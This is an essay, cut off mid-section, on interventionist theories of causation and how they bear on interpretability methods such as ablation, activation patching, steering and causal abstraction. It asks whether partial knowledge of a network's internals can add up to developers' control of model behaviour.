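# Interventionist Causation and the Control of AI Models: Whether Partial Knowledge of Internals Adds Up

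## Interventions, causal models and what control requires

Interventionism is a theory of causation which holds that if C causes E, then altering C in the right way would alter E. Someone who knows that C causes E therefore knows something about how to bring E about or prevent it. Several twentieth-century philosophers defended versions of this idea. Some of them defined causation in terms of human action, which made it hard to account for causes that humans can't manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward avoided this problem by allowing any process that changes C cleanly enough to count as an intervention, whether or not a person carries it out. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) built a theory of explanation on the same idea, in which explaining an outcome means tracing how it would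 have differed if other things had been different.

Researchers now use this theory to study AI models. A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so developers do not start out knowing which part of the calculation does what. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, dates the first attempts to find out by intervening to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force individual units inside networks on or off and watch the output. The practice spread after 2020 and is now a large part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. If developers learn, part by part, what changing the insides of a model would do, will that knowledge be enough to make the model behave as they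 choose?

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but forcing the needle up won't prevent the storm. Low air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, so the two occur together without either affecting the other.

Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Suppose that air pressure is low on 20 days in 100, that the needle points to "low" on exactly those days, and that a storm follows 70% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the rest. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should expect a storm with probability 0.70. Someone who pushes the needle to "low" on a day picked at random should expect one with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18, which is simply the rate for any day. Pearl's notation keeps the two apart:

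P(storm | needle = low) = 0.70

P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.18

The "do" marks a value that something outside the system has set, as opposed to a value that someone has merely observed.

More observations do not always show what an intervention would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two systems of equations that predict the same observations but different results from interventions. With numbers put in for the letters, the first system is Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V stand for outside influences. The second keeps the equation for Y but substitutes it into the equation for Z, giving Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. Both systems therefore fit exactly the same data. If someone raises Y by one unit from outside and leaves X alone, Z rises by three in the first system and does not change in the second. Anyone who wants to change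 Z needs to know which system is correct, and they cannot learn that by observing X, Y and Z.

### What counts as an intervention

Moving a barometer's needle tests whether the needle causes storms only if the experimenter does it properly. If the experimenter checks the air pressure each morning and sets the needle to match, the needle will still correlate with storms, even though the experimenter chose the setting freely. Similarly, if a doctor gives patients a pill that does nothing, some may recover because they believe in the treatment, and the pill will look effective.

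Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock published four conditions in 2003 that rule out cases like these. *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism* (Hoffmann-Kolss, 2023) quotes them in full and illustrates two with a trial of a headache pill. Below, X is the variable to be changed, Y is the outcome and I is the intervention.

- I causes X. Whatever the experimenter does has to make a difference to X.
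- I overrides X's other causes. It works like a switch: while it is on, X no longer depends on the things that normally fix its value.
- I reaches Y only through X. If the experimenter hands over the painkiller with a glass of water, the water may cure a headache that came from dehydration, and the trial then credits the pill with the water's work.
- I is independent of Y's other causes. If the patient has to come in from the hot sun to take the pill, the shade may be what helps.

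```
       X's other causes
              |
              ×    I cuts this link
              |
  I --------> X --------> Y <-------- Z  (Y's other causes)

  An intervention must avoid:
     I --------> Y   by a route that misses X
     I <-------> Z   (I and Z varying together)
```

Under the interventionist test for causation, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or the probability of Y's values, while other interventions hold fixed the variables that are not on the path from X to Y. Because the test requires only some intervention, Hoffmann-Kolss points out that one successful intervention is enough to establish the causal claim, while one failure does not refute it, since a different change to X might have changed Y.

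The definition is circular in a sense, because "causes" appears in the conditions. Defenders of the theory admit this and give up on reducing causation to something more basic. But they argue that the circularity is harmless, because an experimenter can check whether I meets the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. That seems right, and if it were wrong, experiments could not teach us anything new.

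The size of an effect also depends on circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

The background conditions B matter because, unless the effects of X and the other causes simply add up, the same change to X can have a large effect in one setting and none in another. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions and background conditions, and he treats invariance as a matter of degree.

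### A trained network as a causal model

A causal model, in the sense that Pearl and Woodward use, is a set of variables together with a function for each that fixes its value from the values of its causes. A neural network already has this form. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small one:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, for example a sentence turned into numbers. H₁ and H₂ are activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way, and Y is the output. Each f is a layer, whose weights training has fixed. The network contains no randomness of its own, so the same input always gives the same activations and the same scores for possible outputs. (Chatbots vary their answers because a separate step picks words at random according to those scores.)

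To intervene, a researcher pauses the computation at an activation, overwrites its value and lets the rest run. In the causal model, this replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

A toy network small enough to check by hand will be useful for the rest of the discussion. It has one input x, two hidden units and two outputs:

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x)

size = h₁ + h₂,  value = h₁ − h₂

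For x = 3 the hidden units are 3 and 0, so size is 3 and value is 3. For x = −3 they are 0 and 3, so size is 3 and value is −3. Forcing h₁ to zero drops the size output from 3 to 0 at x = 3, but changes nothing at x = −3, because h₁ was already zero. The input serves as the background circumstances B, and a researcher who tried only negative inputs would conclude that h₁ does nothing.

Overwriting h₁ meets Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions almost automatically. The new number replaces the value the input would have produced. The program changes nothing else, including h₂ and the input, so any change in the output must come through h₁. A medical researcher needs placebos, blinding and random assignment even to approximate this. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast between neural networks and weather, brains and economies. They note that researchers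 can read and set every low-level variable in a neural network exactly, and so can test claims about its structure with unusually strict experiments.

Deciding what to treat as a variable is harder. A component is any part of a network that can be changed separately. It can be a whole layer, an attention head (which moves information from one word's position to another's), or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted mixture of many activations). Directions matter because single units often help represent several unrelated concepts, and changing such a unit disturbs all of them.

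### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Researchers use three operations more than any others.

Ablation disables a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If performance on a task collapses, the component mattered for that task.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another input. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". The researcher then reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to produce the answer.

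Steering changes a model's behaviour at run time by altering its internal activations, for example by pushing them along a direction associated with a topic or tone. Adding a fixed amount to an activation does not override its other causes, since the result still depends on the input. For any single input, though, it is equivalent to setting the activation to a specific new value, and in both cases the change affects the output only through that activation.

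All three differ from probing, an older method in which researchers train a small separate program to read a fact from a network's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Like the barometer, a successful probe shows a correlation, here between the activations and the fact, but it doesn't show whether the network uses those activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word.

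A probe can, however, be the starting point for an intervention like the needle experiment. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a word is inside a relative clause, as "ran" is in "the dogs that ran". Then they pushed the activations for a hidden verb across the probes' boundary, towards "inside" or "outside", and measured whether the model still made the verb agree in number with its subject. If BERT uses the boundary, pushing one way should produce more agreement errors and pushing the other way fewer. That pattern should not appear if BERT merely encodes the boundary.

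### A causal claim, knowledge of how to change a behaviour, and control

Knowing how to change a model's behaviour requires more than knowing that a component causes it, and being able to control the behaviour requires more still. Reports on interpretability easily move from claiming one to claiming the next.

One successful intervention is enough to show that a component is a cause. Forcing h₁ to zero at x = 3 changed the size output, so h₁ is a cause of size, and no later experiment will change that.

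Interventional knowledge is knowledge of what would happen to an outcome if given variables were set to given values. For the toy network, this knowledge is complete. If someone sets h₁ to v, then size = v + max(0, −x) and value = v − max(0, −x), for every v and every x. In a real network, researchers typically know only the effects of certain settings of certain components on the inputs they tried.

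Control is the ability to bring about a chosen behaviour, over a stated set of inputs, within stated limits on error and side effects. Suppose an operator wants the size output to be 5, give or take 0.1, for every x between −10 and 10, and may change only h₁. Setting h₁ to 5 works for every input from zero up but fails for negative ones; at x = −3 it gives 8. The operator can correct this by letting the setting depend on the input, so that h₁ is 2 at x = −3. At x = −8, however, this method requires h₁ = −3, which the unit never produces by itself. If the rules forbid such settings, the operator cannot reach the target there, however well they understand the network. If the value output must also stay correct, even complete knowledge of what h₁ does would not give the operator control, because h₁ feeds both outputs and any change to it changes both.

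Under this definition, a claim of control is therefore meaningless until the developer specifies several things. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a chatbot that declines a request is responding to a concept of toxicity or to something superficial that often comes with it, such as the mention of a demographic group. Suppose that patching one component turns refusals on and off across a hundred test prompts. That establishes a causal claim and provides useful interventional knowledge. To claim control over refusals, the developer also has to say which requests the model should refuse, in which languages and phrasings, how many misses are tolerable, and how much damage to its answers on harmless questions is acceptable. If the component tracks the superficial cue, the patch that worked on the test prompts may fail when users phrase things differently.

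Asiaee applies the same discipline to the statistics of such experiments. He treats every reported score as an average over a declared population of inputs and a declared population of interventions, so changing either population changes the claim. In one of his examples, the experimenter swaps each internal coordinate with probability p to test how well an explanation survives the disturbance. A good result at p = 0.1, where the disturbance is mild, does not carry over to p = 0.5, where it is much more severe. Averages can also hide how errors are distributed. A score of 0.95 could reflect small errors across all inputs or total failure on one kind of input that makes up a twentieth of them, and a developer who has promised control over all inputs needs to know which.

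### Three meanings of "complete"

Whether knowledge of a network could ever be complete depends on what that knowledge is meant to cover, and people who disagree often have different things in mind.

A full record of a network's computation, listing every operation it performs, already exists for any model whose weights are available. Geiger and colleagues grant that nothing about the causes of such a model's behaviour is hidden at the lowest level, since the weights and the functions between them determine everything it does.

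A complete account is a usable description that predicts the effect of every intervention in a stated class, for every input in a stated set. It usually involves a high-level model, which is a small causal model with understandable variables.

Complete control is control, as defined above, over every behaviour that someone might want to choose from a stated range.

The full record does not supply a complete account. It lets us find the effect of any single intervention, but only by running the network. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for experiments, has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or roughly 2 × 10⁴³, ways to choose which heads to switch off. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten entries each. Nobody can test all those combinations, and a table of the results would be useless. Predicting what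 an intervention will do requires a description that is shorter than the network but still gives the right answer. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same point about explanation in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A language model could be written out as a single enormous mathematical function, but that description alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

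Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, raises a difficulty for interventionists. On Woodward's early formulations, the best explanation is the one that answers the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, the full record of a network is a better explanation than any readable summary of it, because the record answers all of those questions. The basic theory of causation therefore does not supply the requirement that a complete account be "usable", meaning that people with limited time and memory can work with it. This requirement is reasonable when the aim is for people to control a machine, but it makes completeness depend partly on who is using the account and what tools they have. A description that no engineer could use unaided might be usable with a good search program.

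The full record does not supply complete control either. It gives the behaviour that results from any input and setting, whereas control requires finding a setting that produces a wanted behaviour on every input that matters, including those nobody has tried. Working backwards from a result can be much harder than computing it, and cryptographers rely on this. The hash function SHA-256 is public and quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that yields a chosen output. Neural networks are not designed to resist inversion in this way, and for many behaviours a search for a good setting succeeds quite easily. However, no amount of reading the weights guarantees that the search will succeed. In the toy network, it fails simply because no permitted setting produces the wanted behaviour.

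The weights also don't define the wanted behaviour. They determine which words the model produces, but whether those words amount to a refusal, a lie or sound medical advice is a judgement. Someone has to turn that judgement into a measurable outcome before it makes sense to ask which interventions change that outcome.

Three views of partial knowledge start from this point. The first is that it accumulates, with each well-tested intervention adding to what developers can predict and change, and that they can measure their progress towards control. The second, more pessimistic view is that knowledge of a network's internals can never be complete, because there are too many interactions, too many inputs, or too many rival descriptions that fit the same experiments, so control that depends on complete knowledge can never be achieved. The third is that control does not require complete knowledge.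 Engineers and doctors manage systems that they understand only in part, and on this view a developer needs to know the few things that affect the behaviour in question and have some way of noticing and correcting errors. Someone could hold both the second and third views. The first conflicts with the second only if progress towards control requires complete knowledge.

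## Woodward's account: causal knowledge that comes in degrees

Partial knowledge can accumulate towards control only if it is useful while still partial. Woodward's theory gives a reason to think it is. Someone who knows how an outcome responds to a few changes already knows how to produce a few results, and by learning how it responds to further changes, they learn how to produce more.

### What a causal relation tells us, and where it stops holding

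Woodward starts with a textbook problem in physics. A long straight wire carries an evenly spread electric charge, and a physicist wants to explain the strength of the electric field near it. The answer is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the strength of the field as it is, and it also gives the strength that the field would have if things were different. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Swapping copper for iron makes no difference. Woodward calls these answers to "what if things had been different" questions, and he holds that anything that answers a range of them counts as an explanation.

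Many philosophers had asked for more. On their view an explanation needs a law of nature, and a law has no exceptions. Woodward's counterexample is an equation for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are the height that each unit of water or fertilizer adds, and U stands for everything unmeasured. The equation is not a law, and it fails if the plant gets far too much water or is heated to 1,000°C. But for modest changes it correctly predicts what an extra litre of water would do, so a gardener can act on it. Woodward points out that Coulomb's law, from which physicists derive the formula for the wire, also fails at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter. The law and the plant equation differ in the range of conditions under which they hold, which is a matter of degree.

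*Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward 2003) still sets a minimum threshold, with a continuum above it. A relation crosses the threshold if it holds under some interventions that ought to change the outcome, and above the threshold some relations hold under more interventions than others. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" falls below it. The generalization may be true, and it stays true when the weather changes, but putting a penny in the pocket won't turn the penny into a dime, so the generalization fails under exactly the interventions that would test it.

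Woodward also says that people can use a relation to explain without knowing where its range ends. That seems right for explanation. If a plant got two litres a week, the equation can explain its height even if nobody knows how much water would kill it. Choosing how much to water next year is riskier, because the gardener has to know that the new amount is still inside the range. Control therefore needs some knowledge of the range as well as the relation.

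### Comparing explanations by where they hold

Hitchcock and Woodward consider an explanation deeper when the relation it describes holds under a wider range of interventions on the system in question, regardless of how many other systems it covers. Suppose biologists find one neural circuit in animals as different as snails and humans, and another in a single species of snail. The description of the first circuit covers more animals, but if both descriptions hold under the same changes to the circuits, neither is deeper. Similarly, a finding does not hold under more interventions in any one language model just because researchers have repeated it in ten.

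Two ranges are easiest to compare when one contains the other. In the earlier example, the original system of equations was Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, and the rewritten system replaced the equation for Z with Z = 7X + W. Suppose the original describes the real mechanism. Both systems then correctly predict that raising X by one unit raises Z by seven, but only the original correctly predicts what happens when someone sets Y directly. The interventions the rewritten system gets right are therefore a proper subset of those the original gets right. Woodward uses a similar pair to show that we can sometimes rank two explanations without measuring the size of either range.

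The original pair is also more stable when the mechanism itself changes. If the effect of X on Y goes from 2 to 4, only one number in the original pair changes. In the rewritten system two numbers change, because the 7 also becomes 13. Woodward compares a system like the original to a machine whose parts can change independently. Partial knowledge of such a machine remains useful because what someone knows about one part stays true when another part changes. He doesn't claim that real plants, or other natural systems, always work like this.

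Often neither range contains the other. In the toy network, h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x) and the size output is h₁ + h₂. Suppose that three researchers each propose a rule for the size output when someone sets h₁ to v:

```
           Rule C: size = v + max(0, −x)
              (correct for every x)
                /               \
   Rule A: size = v        Rule B: size = v − x
   (correct for x ≥ 0)     (correct for x ≤ 0)
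```

Rule C is better than Rule A or Rule B, because its range contains both of theirs. Rules A and B can't be ranked against each other, because their ranges meet only at x = 0, and everywhere else one is right and the other wrong. Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

When two ranges overlap but neither contains the other, Hitchcock and Woodward suggest preferring the relation that is more accurate in the overlap, or the one whose range more squarely covers the actual circumstances. An operator who expects mostly positive inputs should therefore prefer Rule A. This advice is sensible, but it makes the ranking depend on the operator's circumstances as well as on the rules.

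Rule C also turns a condition that an earlier rule left in the background into a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward consider this perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. For example, Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but it works only near the surface of the earth and fails on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so a physicist can use them to work out the fall in either place. Rule A assumes a positive input, just as Galileo's law assumes that the object falls near the earth's surface.

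Whether a relation holds may also depend on how someone makes the change. A gardener who pours a whole season's water on a plant on the last day won't get a tall plant, even though the total is correct. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would cover this case. But deeper theories can be less accurate. A theory of plant physiology might cover far more conditions than the simple equation yet predict the height of ordinary garden plants less well, so a gardener who only wants taller plants may do better with the simple equation.

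Scattered successes do not make a usable range, as another of their examples shows. In a simplified version with numbers, Galileo's law is h = 4.9t², with the height h in metres and the time t in seconds. Compare it with this altered law:

h + (h − 1)(h − 2)(h − 3) = 4.9t²

At heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres the added term is zero, so the two laws agree. At 4 metres Galileo's law gives a fall time of about 0.90 seconds and the altered law gives 1.43. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a law to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. They require a relation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. An experimenter who tested only the first three heights could not tell the two laws apart, and would need more tests or a good reason to expect smooth behaviour between those heights.

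Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* and his papers with Hitchcock speak of a "wider range" of interventions. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a 2012 conference abstract, objects that a wider range can't mean a larger number of interventions. A relation that holds when a driver moves the gear stick with one particular hand movement also holds for infinitely many slightly different movements. Every explanatory relation therefore holds under infinitely many interventions, so counting interventions can't rank the relations.

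The objection is correct about counting, but ranges can still be compared by containment. The range from 0 to 10 litres contains the range from 0 to 5, although each includes infinitely many amounts. Comparing lengths also works, but only after someone chooses a scale. On an ordinary scale the range from 10 to 100 is ten times as long as the range from 1 to 10, while on a logarithmic scale they are equally long. To turn a partial order into a single score, someone has to decide how much each intervention matters. According to the abstract, Woodward hints in his book that this depends on the context of the explanation.

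### Stability, proportionality and specificity

Causal relations can differ greatly in usefulness. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) describes three properties that account for much of the difference.

Stability is the extent to which a relation continues to hold as background conditions change. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) opens with an example in which Suzy hits a fragile bottle with a large rock and shatters it. The same throw would have shattered it on another day or in another room. Suppose instead that she misses, the noise startles a cat, and the cat knocks the bottle over and breaks it. Her throw is still a cause, but the bottle would have survived if the cat had been asleep, so this is a less reliable way to break a bottle than a direct hit.

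No relation is stable under every change in background conditions, so someone has to choose which changes count. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe argues that people base this choice on value judgements as well as probability. He imagines a woman whose genes lead to illiteracy only under a certain background condition. People's value judgements about that condition partly determine whether they consider what would happen without it, and whether they judge her genes to be the cause. A developer who says a result is stable "under normal use" has made a similar choice about what is normal.

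Proportionality concerns how much detail a description of the cause should include. Suppose a lift sounds an alarm whenever its load exceeds 600 kg, and today it carries 731 kg. "The load was 731 kg" is true and names a cause, but "the load was over 600 kg" is more useful because it shows exactly which changes would have kept the alarm silent. The extra detail in the first description might lead someone to think that removing one kilogram would silence the alarm.

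*Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that this property can conflict with depth. The abstract compares two generalizations about why some water in a freezer is frozen. One can be used to answer a wider variety of what-if questions, but the other seems to explain more because it cites a cause at the right level of detail. If that is correct, a generalization that holds under a wider range of interventions does not always explain more. The conflict is milder for control, since an operator can use the detailed rule for unusual cases and the simple one otherwise.

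Specificity concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the dial lets a listener choose between many stations. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, express this as a number by using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It measures how much someone learns about the effect, on average, from being told which setting an intervention gave the cause:

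I(C; E) = Σ p(c) × p(e | do(c)) × log₂[ p(e | do(c)) / p(e) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a setting c and an effect e. Take a switch with two equally likely positions, each with its own effect. Each position contributes ½ × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. For a dial with eight equally likely positions, each again with its own effect, every position contributes ⅛ × log₂ 8 = ⅜, and the total is 3 bits. Changing the wiring or the pattern of use changes the answer:

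| Device | Use of the settings | Distinct effects | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-position switch | Equal | 2 | 1 bit |
| Eight-position dial | Equal | 8 | 3 bits |
| Eight-position dial, with four positions wired to each effect | Equal | 2 | 1 bit |
| Eight-position dial | One position 93% of the time, the others 1% each | 8 | 0.56 bits |

The last dial has the same mechanism as the 3-bit dial but scores lower than the switch. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined until someone supplies a probability for each state of the cause. They tried the measure on a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA, comparing coding DNA with other factors. For a developer, giving a component's states equal probabilities would measure how much an operator could vary the output by setting that component. Using the frequencies that occur in normal running would measure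 how much the component actually varies the output. Both measures are reasonable, but a developer can't substitute one for the other.

A high score also doesn't guarantee control, because the effect an operator wants may not be among the many they can choose from. Woodward connects specificity with another ideal, in which each cause has only one effect. The unit h₁ in the toy network falls short of this ideal because it affects both outputs.

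### Cartwright's gap between finding causes and using them

Everything so far assumes that people who have found a cause can put it to use. Cartwright and Efstathiou (2007), in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, argue that philosophers have not justified this assumption. Theories of causation tend to explain either why our methods find causes or why causes are useful for changing things, and Cartwright and Efstathiou can't find one that explains both.

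They accept that Woodward's test finds causes. Cartwright, whose doubt is about the next step, had even proved a theorem in the test's favour, for systems of linear equations without randomness and given some basic assumptions about causal laws. According to the theorem, among the relations that follow from such a system's causal laws, the causal laws themselves are exactly those that keep holding when someone intervenes on their causes.

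Suppose researchers exclude an interfering factor N from an experiment and find that C produces E. This establishes that C produces E when N is absent, but it does not logically follow that C produces E when N is present, as it may well be outside the laboratory.

The structure behind a causal relation may also change. Pressing a lever browns the bread in a toaster but speeds up a car, because different machinery connects the lever to the result. Toasters are built to withstand people pressing their levers, but economies are more fragile. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when they expect a policy, which may destroy the regularity the policy relied on.

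Woodward has part of an answer. On his account, a causal relation need not hold everywhere, and its range is part of what we need to know about it. Evidence that C produces E when N is absent supports a claim about those conditions. The claim is useful within them, so causal knowledge isn't worthless. But anyone who gives this answer concedes most of what Cartwright and Efstathiou say, because acting in a new setting requires separate evidence that the setting lies within the range.

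In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward adds a requirement called modularity. As Cartwright and Efstathiou read it, each genuine cause must allow at least one intervention that changes only that cause and its effects. They object that this supports predictions only about unusually clean interventions, which governments rarely have. They also object to how he combines the requirements, because evidence that a causal law passes the test for being found gives no reason to expect that it will pass the separate test for being usable. In an earlier exchange, Hausman and Woodward (2004) said in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* that some of Cartwright's criticisms had not persuaded them, but they limited their reply to defending a different argument.

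The complaint about clean interventions has less force for neural networks, since a developer can intervene cleanly by overwriting an activation. The rest of the argument applies to networks too. Retraining changes the weights, the structure that a network's causal relations depend on, and users type inputs that the experiments didn't include.

Cartwright's alternative is to look for capacities, which are powers that make the same contribution wherever they are present. A magnet attracts metal in the laboratory and in the kitchen, so what we learn about it in one place applies in the other. But she and Efstathiou admit that this knowledge supports only weak predictions. If an earring is stuck between two floorboards, the magnet will pull on it, but it may not come out. Predicting whether it will requires knowing every other force on the earring and how the forces combine. Physics has a rule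 for adding forces, but Cartwright and Efstathiou doubt that most other kinds of causes have a similar rule. Without one, the behaviour of the whole would remain uncertain even if we knew what each part contributes in every setting.

### Whether the theory has to say what causation is

*Taking Control* (Strandin 2020), a doctoral monograph from Stockholm University, examines five theories that connect causation with manipulation or intervention, from R. G. Collingwood's to Woodward's, and concludes that none can tell us what causal claims mean. It argues that their conditions are too weak to define causation, mainly because the definitions use causal terms that cannot be removed.

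Circularity can make a definition weak. Suppose that X causes Y if and only if some intervention on X would change Y, and that an intervention on X must itself cause X to change. If the word "causes" applied to nothing at all, there would be no interventions, so no X would pass the test and the definition would still be satisfied. Because the definition is compatible with there being no causes anywhere, it can't give the whole meaning of the word.

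This objection is about meaning, so the earlier reply about how experimenters test causal claims does not answer it. But a theory of causation need not offer a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest aim, common among statisticians, of clarifying causal claims by showing how they relate to manipulation and probability. Strandin also considers this kind of defence and argues that it fails because of the circularity, at least as an analysis of the concept.

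But Strandin keeps the part of the theory that matters most for control. He argues that Woodward's account contains a true sufficient condition for causation, which can support sound rules for drawing causal conclusions from experiments. He recommends treating the account as a theory of intervention and dropping the claim that it explains what causation is, which an engineer could do without changing any experiments.

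Woodward's later position is close to this in spirit. In *A Functional Account of Causation*, Woodward (2014) proposes to understand causal thinking through its goals and purposes rather than through metaphysics or our intuitions about examples. In the subtitle of the published version, he calls usefulness "the Only Standard That Matters". By that standard, the lack of a definition is a serious fault only if it leads people to draw worse conclusions or make worse decisions, and Strandin gives no reason to think that it does. The functional account therefore answers Strandin's objection by giving up the ambition he criticizes, and it leaves open what causation is.

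The functional account does much less to answer Cartwright. If usefulness is the standard, it matters a great deal whether a relation found in one setting can be used in another, and the general usefulness of causal thinking does not settle any particular case. The account does give researchers a reason to change how they gather evidence. An experimenter who knows what a result is for can vary the conditions likely to differ when it is used, and can test the kind of change people will actually make. The gardener, for example, would test the equation in next year's soil, with the watering can they intend to use.

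## Causal abstraction: stating what a network does as predictions about interventions

The gardener's equation predicts exactly what an extra litre of water will do, so it is easy to test. Claims about the inside of a neural network are often much vaguer. "The model adds the first two numbers before it adds the third" sounds like a claim about causes, but it doesn't specify which activations a researcher could change or what would happen as a result. Causal abstraction is a theory that turns such a claim into a list of predictions about interventions. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues have applied it to neural networks since about 2020. The theory gives the most exact form of the view that knowledge of a model's internals can accumulate.

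### When a small model correctly describes a large network

The researcher begins by writing the hypothesis as a high-level model. For the claim about addition, it is

S = x + y,  output = S + z

The researcher then needs an alignment map, which specifies which activations carry S and which of their states count as S = 5, S = 6 and so on. Every value of S needs at least one matching state, but the map can omit some activations and leave some states unlabeled.

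Suppose someone changes the network's activations and wants to know the result in high-level terms. They can run the changed network and translate its final state with the alignment map, or they can translate the change into a change to the high-level model and run that model instead. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods give the same answer for every intervention the map covers.

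```
  change to the network ----- run the network ------> network's state
          |                                                |
      translate                                        translate
          v                                                v
  change to the          ----- run the high-level --> high-level state
  high-level model             model                  (must be the same

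by both routes)
```

In symbols, the condition is

τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

where Lᵢ is the state of the network after intervention i, τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and the right-hand side is the state of the high-level model after the translated intervention. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour as well as experiments on the internals.

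Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 as a test of whether two causal models with different variables can both correctly describe the same system. Their version does not restrict how high-level variables relate to low-level ones. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables. This is too strict for most trained networks, where the same units help represent several quantities at once, so Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover overlapping groups.

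They also show that an alignment map of Beckers and Halpern's kind does only three things to a network: it drops some variables, merges groups of variables into single ones, and merges values that it treats as the same. Two of these operations correspond to ideas in Woodward's theory. Dropping a variable is safe if the remaining relations are stable when that variable changes. Merging values is a matter of proportionality, like ignoring the exact load in the lift alarm example.

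### Testing a hypothesis about addition

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks that one of its components, C, carries the sum S = x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the input (4, 5, 6), it outputs 15, and S is 9.

The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the activation of C. Then they run it again on the base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace C's activation with the saved one. The third number is still 3, so the high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

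| | High-level model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | S = 3, output 6 | C in its state for the base, output 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | S = 9, output 15 | C in its state for the source, output 15 |
| Base, with S or C from the source | S = 9, output 12 | Output should be 12 |

This is activation patching, which researchers call an interchange intervention when it tests a high-level model. In the France and Germany example, researchers might count any shift towards "Paris" as a sign that a component matters. A high-level model, however, predicts a specific answer, so an answer of 9 here would show that C matters but would still count against the hypothesis.

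An answer of 12 agrees with the hypothesis, but it also agrees with others. Each number in the source is 3 more than the matching number in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A different source separates the possibilities:

| What C carries | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 8 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
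| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 4 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Even if the network gives the predicted answer for every base and source, C might hold x and y separately and leave the addition to a later layer. A swap would then move both numbers together and produce the same answers. This is a success under the theory, because the alignment map can give the state for "4 and 5" and the state for "3 and 6" the same label, S = 9. Agreement therefore supports the claim that putting C into any state labelled 9 makes the answer 9 + z, but it doesn't show that the network has already added x and y by that point. To find out, the researcher could look for a part of C that can be swapped to change x without changing y. If there is one, C still holds the two numbers separately.

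Disagreement is also informative. An answer of 9 with the first source suggests that C carries only one of the numbers. An answer of 6 suggests either that C doesn't matter or that another part of the network makes up for the change. An answer of 7, which isn't in the table for that source, might mean that the swap created a combination of activations that the network can't handle.

One wrong answer refutes the claim that the high-level model, with this alignment map, is an exact abstraction, because that claim is about all the covered interventions. In the basic interventionist test, by contrast, one success is decisive and one failure is not. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the network never computes S, since the researcher may have looked for S in the wrong place.

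### Scoring a hypothesis that is mostly right

Trained networks rarely match a simple model every time, so researchers usually report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted output ÷ swaps tested

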